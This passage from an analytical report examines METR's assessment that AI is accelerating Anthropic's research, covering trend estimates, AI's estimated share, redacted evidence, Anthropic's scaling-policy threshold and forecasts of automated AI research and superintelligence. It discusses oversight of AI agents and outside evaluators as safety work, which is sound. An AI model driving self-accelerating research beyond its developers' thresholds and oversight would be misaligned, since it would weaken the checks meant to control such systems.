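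The comparison also shows how an industry can seem to accelerate repeatedly when each company has sped up only once. The best models came first from OpenAI and then from Anthropic, so a trend line through the best models includes both speed-ups. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes a similar effect in revenue. The combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it increased.

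nostalgebraist's explanation has a gap, because Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, well before its progress sped up. The company would have to have scaled up this kind of training much later than it first used it. That is possible, and coding agents were not good enough in 2024 to have caused OpenAI's acceleration, so a developer's pace can clearly double for other reasons. The objection leaves METR's estimate of the pace intact. It mainly weakens the case that AI caused it.

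### How much is due to AI?

METR believes that factors other than AI probably played a large role in the acceleration in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI was probably responsible for most of it, "perhaps" about 80 percent. METR calls this a guess with substantial uncertainty. METR partly anticipates nostalgebraist's point, since better reasoning training could explain the early part of the increase and AI assistance the later part.

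The public evidence for the 80 percent is thin. Anthropic's employees disagreed about how much of the acceleration was due to AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls in October, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

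METR also found that AI working on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers reported "signs of life". The acceleration METR describes therefore comes mainly from people working with AI.

A percentage of an acceleration needs some interpretation. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the AI Futures Project, estimate that METR's numbers imply a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. This is the result if the causes multiply, with AI responsible for 80 percent of the increase on a logarithmic scale:

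2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

All other causes would then contribute a factor of 2^0.2, or about 1.15, since 1.74 × 1.15 is about 2. If the causes added up instead, AI would account for 80 percent of the extra speed, and its factor would be 1.8. The difference between 1.74 and 1.8 is trivial compared with the uncertainty in METR's estimate. With an overall rate of 1.3, the same formula gives AI a factor of about 1.2, and with an overall rate of 3, about 2.4. If AI caused only half of a twofold acceleration, its factor would be about 1.4.

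Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, calculated how much faster researchers would have to work to double the overall pace of AI progress. Larger training runs also contribute to progress, so doubling the pace through research alone would require research to go perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She used a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. If labour and compute matter about equally to research, researchers would have to work 4 to 9 times as fast, which is the square of that range.

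She then raised the figure to about 10, because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner and researchers need increasing help to keep up the new pace. This is close to the 12-fold gain in the staff polls, but the match is weak support for either number because the polls are informal and her calculation assumes that AI alone doubles the pace. With the lower factor of 1.7 and the weights from Greenblatt's rule, the required uplift is a little under 4 before adjusting for the easier ideas running out sooner.

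### Bottlenecks and diminishing returns

METR reported no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), this finding covers the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks, so readers can't tell which constraints on acceleration METR considered or how close any of them was to preventing it.

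Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that the speed-up in progress so far may rule out the view, held by some economists, that compute is such a strict bottleneck that extra research labour would make little difference. That view is wrong if labour produced most of a twofold acceleration while compute kept growing at its old rate. Compute could still become a bottleneck later, which Davidson always considered more plausible. Some new methods may also work only in larger models, in which case faster researchers would have to wait for more compute to find them.

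Davidson's argument depends on METR being right about what caused the acceleration. If reasoning training produced most of it, the past year is much weaker evidence of what happens when labour grows faster than compute. In a revised version dated 18 November, Davidson made his conclusion about AI's effect conditional on taking METR's assessment at face value.

### What Anthropic redacted

According to METR, Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny summarises the withheld items as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

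The withheld estimates of algorithmic progress would help to separate the effects of better methods from those of larger training runs, and the withheld intermediate measures could show which parts of development had sped up. The published assessment gives no rate of acceleration for separate stages such as pretraining and reinforcement learning, and no figures for how much AI contributed to each.

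Outsiders can test Anthropic's released models and fit their own trends, and nostalgebraist finds the late-2025 change in the ordinary ECI without using internal data. They can also see how METR's result changes with its assumptions. But they can't test the unreleased models, examine METR's reasons for the 80 percent, or judge whether the redacted evidence justifies its overall estimate.

METR wrote that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Full public access would not have settled every question, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure what to conclude from it.

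Anthropic did not immediately comment when the Associated Press asked about the assessment. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, later agreed with much of it in a post on X, which Brinsa quotes. He confirmed that AI was accelerating Anthropic's research but said the exact amount was "hard to say". He conceded that the redactions would make METR's work harder for outsiders to verify, but defended them by citing commercial secrecy and the risk that competitors would use the details to speed up their own research. This is a plausible reason to withhold a training method but a weaker one to withhold every summary measure, though some of those measures might also reveal which approaches work.

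### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles the risks of more capable models, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, the version in force since July 2026 sets two conditions for reaching it. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to its research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI automating research rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

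Anthropic's public Risk Report in August acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that the private version, which METR read, was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

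METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment and the policy's wording that Anthropic had already met it.

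Her reading is reasonable, but METR's figures don't settle whether it is right. METR compared the current pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. Part of METR's baseline period was slow for Anthropic, so the ratio under the policy could be lower than 2. It could also be higher if AI was already helping during METR's baseline period.

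The second condition can also be read in more than one way. A factor of 1.7 is too low if AI has to produce the whole doubling, but METR's estimate of 80 percent is enough if AI only has to be a plausible cause of most of it. But the policy applies as soon as Anthropic *expects* progress at twice the old rate, and Anthropic is close to expecting that, since it wrote in its own prospectus that the threshold may be imminent. The public statement in August gave little indication of how close the private estimate was to the threshold.

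### From a measured pace to forecasts

Lifland and colleagues had not expected an acceleration this large. Less than three months earlier, its probability for November 2026 was below 4 percent under even their most aggressive model. They all now forecast that AI able to replace the best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

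These forecasts go beyond METR's estimate, which covered how fast scores were rising on well-specified tasks over about a year. To predict that AI will replace researchers, they have to assume that the rise will continue and carry over to open-ended research, including choosing what to study. Cotra's extrapolation also assumes that each improvement in AI will speed up the next enough to outweigh diminishing returns. Davidson, who also expects full automation sooner than he did before, considers the evidence for this last assumption far from overwhelming.

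### OpenAI, Google and outside assessors

No comparable assessment of OpenAI or Google seems to exist. nostalgebraist's analysis of the public index suggests that OpenAI's rate of progress rose in 2024 and has been roughly steady since, while Anthropic now improves faster. If so, OpenAI's pace is double what it was in early 2024 but almost the same as in METR's baseline period. That steadiness would be surprising if AI assistance were the main cause of Anthropic's acceleration, because OpenAI's researchers also use coding agents heavily.

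Google is even harder to assess. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI multiplied the overall speed of progress by 1.15 to 1.2, compared with 1.6 for engineering work alone. Its guess for Google DeepMind was much lower, because the lab's models were worse at coding and machine-learning research. According to the essay, the gain could be substantially larger if many of the lab's staff were using Anthropic's models. These are one observer's guesses, and the overall figure is well below METR's later estimate for Anthropic.

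Anthropic has begun to publish its own measures. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures for how much of the company's research AI carries out, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its compute. Anthropic also plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations to monitor measures like these, verify safety practices and report incidents, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Independent checks of the compute figures would be particularly useful because METR had planned to examine how Anthropic split its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.
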